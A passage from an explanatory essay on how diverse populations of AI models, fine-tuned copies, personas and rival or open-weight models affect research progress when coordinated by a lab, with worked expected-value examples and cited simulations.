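In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as stated and argued that it was trivial once repaired. In a large enough pool, the team of best individuals consists entirely of copies of the single best solver. These copies sometimes get stuck, whereas the varied group has, by assumption, someone who can always make progress. The theorem therefore does not show that a varied group of people will outperform a group of able people, who would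 not be identical.

That is a serious objection to using the theorem as advice on hiring people. It matters less for a laboratory that runs its best model a thousand times, because its team does consist of copies. The harder condition for such a laboratory to meet is that every inferior solution can be improved by at least one available model. If Y also got stuck at level 3, adding it to X would not help. The evidence of shared favourites and shared errors suggests that today's models get stuck in some of the same places.

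The condition that everyone agrees on what is better is also hard to meet when a task has no automatic score. On a leaderboard, a weak model's bad suggestion scores lower and the team ignores it, but in open-ended research the team might adopt the suggestion and abandon something better.

### Making one model more varied

A laboratory could also try to get variety from its own model. To illustrate the drawback of identical copies, Trammell says that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. The two argued for years about what the theory meant, while a hundred Einsteins would have shared the same biases.

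Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones, because artificial neural networks are much more malleable than brains. Developers could fine-tune copies by training each one further on different material, or use continual learning, in which each copy keeps learning from its own work.

He offers this as a forecast and does not test it. Fine-tuned copies would still share most of what they learned in their original training, and somebody would have to decide how to make them differ. If the coordinator's own model chose the training material, its prior would influence the whole population. Continual learning may reduce this problem, because agents on different projects would learn from different results. But separate development within one company does not guarantee different habits. In Arcadia Impact's repeated blog-post task, two different Claude models settled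 on the same odd statistic.

Changing the prompt takes less compute than retraining, but seems to achieve less. Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, had GPT-4o-mini write research ideas, criticise them and revise them. They measured the share of ideas that were not near-duplicates. Giving the agent that wrote and revised ideas a specialist persona, for example in physics or psychology, raised the share from 77% to 81%. Using three rounds of criticism and revision instead of one, without a persona, raised the share to 85%.

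Another option is to personalize a model's advice to each researcher. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with a community of 100 scientists, who each make 20 yes-or-no choices about methods, tools and beliefs. The value of each choice depends on five others, so a change that helps one scientist can harm another. In each round, a scientist can flip one choice at random, copy a more successful colleague, or ask an AI, which can advise on only four choices. The ordinary AI recommends what one of the most successful scientists chose for those four. The personalized AI tries all 16 combinations and recommends the best one for the scientist who asked.

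The ordinary AI made scientists more alike, and the community settled on a poor solution. Scientists who used a personalized AI infrequently stayed about as varied as scientists without any AI, and their community did best. Those who used it often improved quickly and then stalled. Late in the simulation, the AI rarely suggested anything better for its four choices, but each request still took up a turn that the scientist could have spent exploring.

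When scientists used the personalized AI frequently, the most successful community was one in which only half of them had it. Those scientists made fast early gains, while the others kept exploring and found improvements the AI could not suggest. This suggests that combining different ways of searching helps, although the simulation had only one AI system and so did not test a mixture of models. The results also depend on the problem, since frequent use of the personalized AI became an advantage when O'Brien and colleagues made each choice depend on ten others.

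Research agents could run into the same limit. A laboratory might start copies of one model from different projects and give them different personas, yet find that they can all change only the same few things. A model with different training might be able to change something else.

### Mixing models under one coordinator

A laboratory can use both a coordinator and a mixed population of models, and each makes the other more useful. In the 12-agent example, the coordinator leaves out D because it rates D at 0.02, although the true probability is 0.4. Suppose a second model rates D as promising, but its agents find the result on a live direction only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for the first model's agents. The laboratory still has room for 12 agents in total.

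| How the laboratory uses the second model | Expected results |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.13 |
| Three of its agents replace one agent each on A, B and C | 1.10 |
| Three of its agents replace the same three agents, but work on D | 1.29 |
| It suggests D, and three of the first model's agents work on D | 1.41 |

Replacing good agents with weaker ones on familiar directions lowers the total. Assigning the weaker agents to direction D raises it, because no other agents are working there. The laboratory does best when it takes the suggestion from the second model and has its own stronger agents do the work. A model too weak to do research may therefore still be useful for suggesting research directions, which takes far less computing power than running agents.

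The second model's suggestion achieves nothing, though, if the coordinator can still reject D on its own rating alone. If either model's approval is enough, more bad directions will also pass, as they did with two judges in a polyarchy. Reserving a small number of agents for directions on which the models disagree would limit the effort spent on bad ones. Testing these disputed directions would also be better than picking at random from everything the coordinator rates poorly, although the laboratory would still need a random sample to find directions that both models underrate.

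Shared failures also change which assignments are best. The 12-agent example assumes that agents fail independently, so a second agent on A adds 0.150 expected results. If the second agent is a copy of the same model and shares the first one's outcome 60% of the time, it adds only 0.060. That copy would be more useful on C, where the first agent adds 0.100. An equally good agent from a model that fails independently would still add 0.150 on A. A coordinator should therefore spread copies of one model more widely than the original rule suggests, and use a different model for a second attempt at its best direction.

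### Access to rival models

A laboratory can run its own model on as many chips as it has, but it usually has to pay to use a competitor's. Tang and Yang's budget covered GPT-5.4 for only about 1% of their runs. A large laboratory has more money, but it might also want millions of agents.

Secrecy is probably a greater obstacle. To get useful suggestions from a rival's model, a laboratory has to describe its problem, and perhaps what has already failed, to a company that wants to solve the same problem. Developers' terms of use also commonly restrict customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing model, which is what an AI laboratory would be doing. And a rival may keep its newest model for its own researchers.

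Open-weight models avoid the secrecy problem, because a laboratory can download them and run them on its own machines. They may be less capable than the laboratory's own model, but this matters less if they are used to suggest directions. However, using many of them does not guarantee variety. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 43 open-weight models were given a similar request for a metaphor involving time, and 90.2% of their answers mentioned a river, a higher share than among the 15 commercial models. A laboratory would have to test which models add directions that its own model leaves out.

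If rivals did share their models, their research might become more alike. Suppose two laboratories have 12 agents each. One laboratory's model lists research directions A, B and C, and the other's lists three different directions that are just as promising. Each laboratory expects to find 1.13 results, and together they expect 2.26 different ones. If both laboratories use both models, each has six directions, and the number of results it expects from its 12 agents rises to 1.85. But both now work on the same six directions, so the number of different results they expect together falls slightly, to 2.23.
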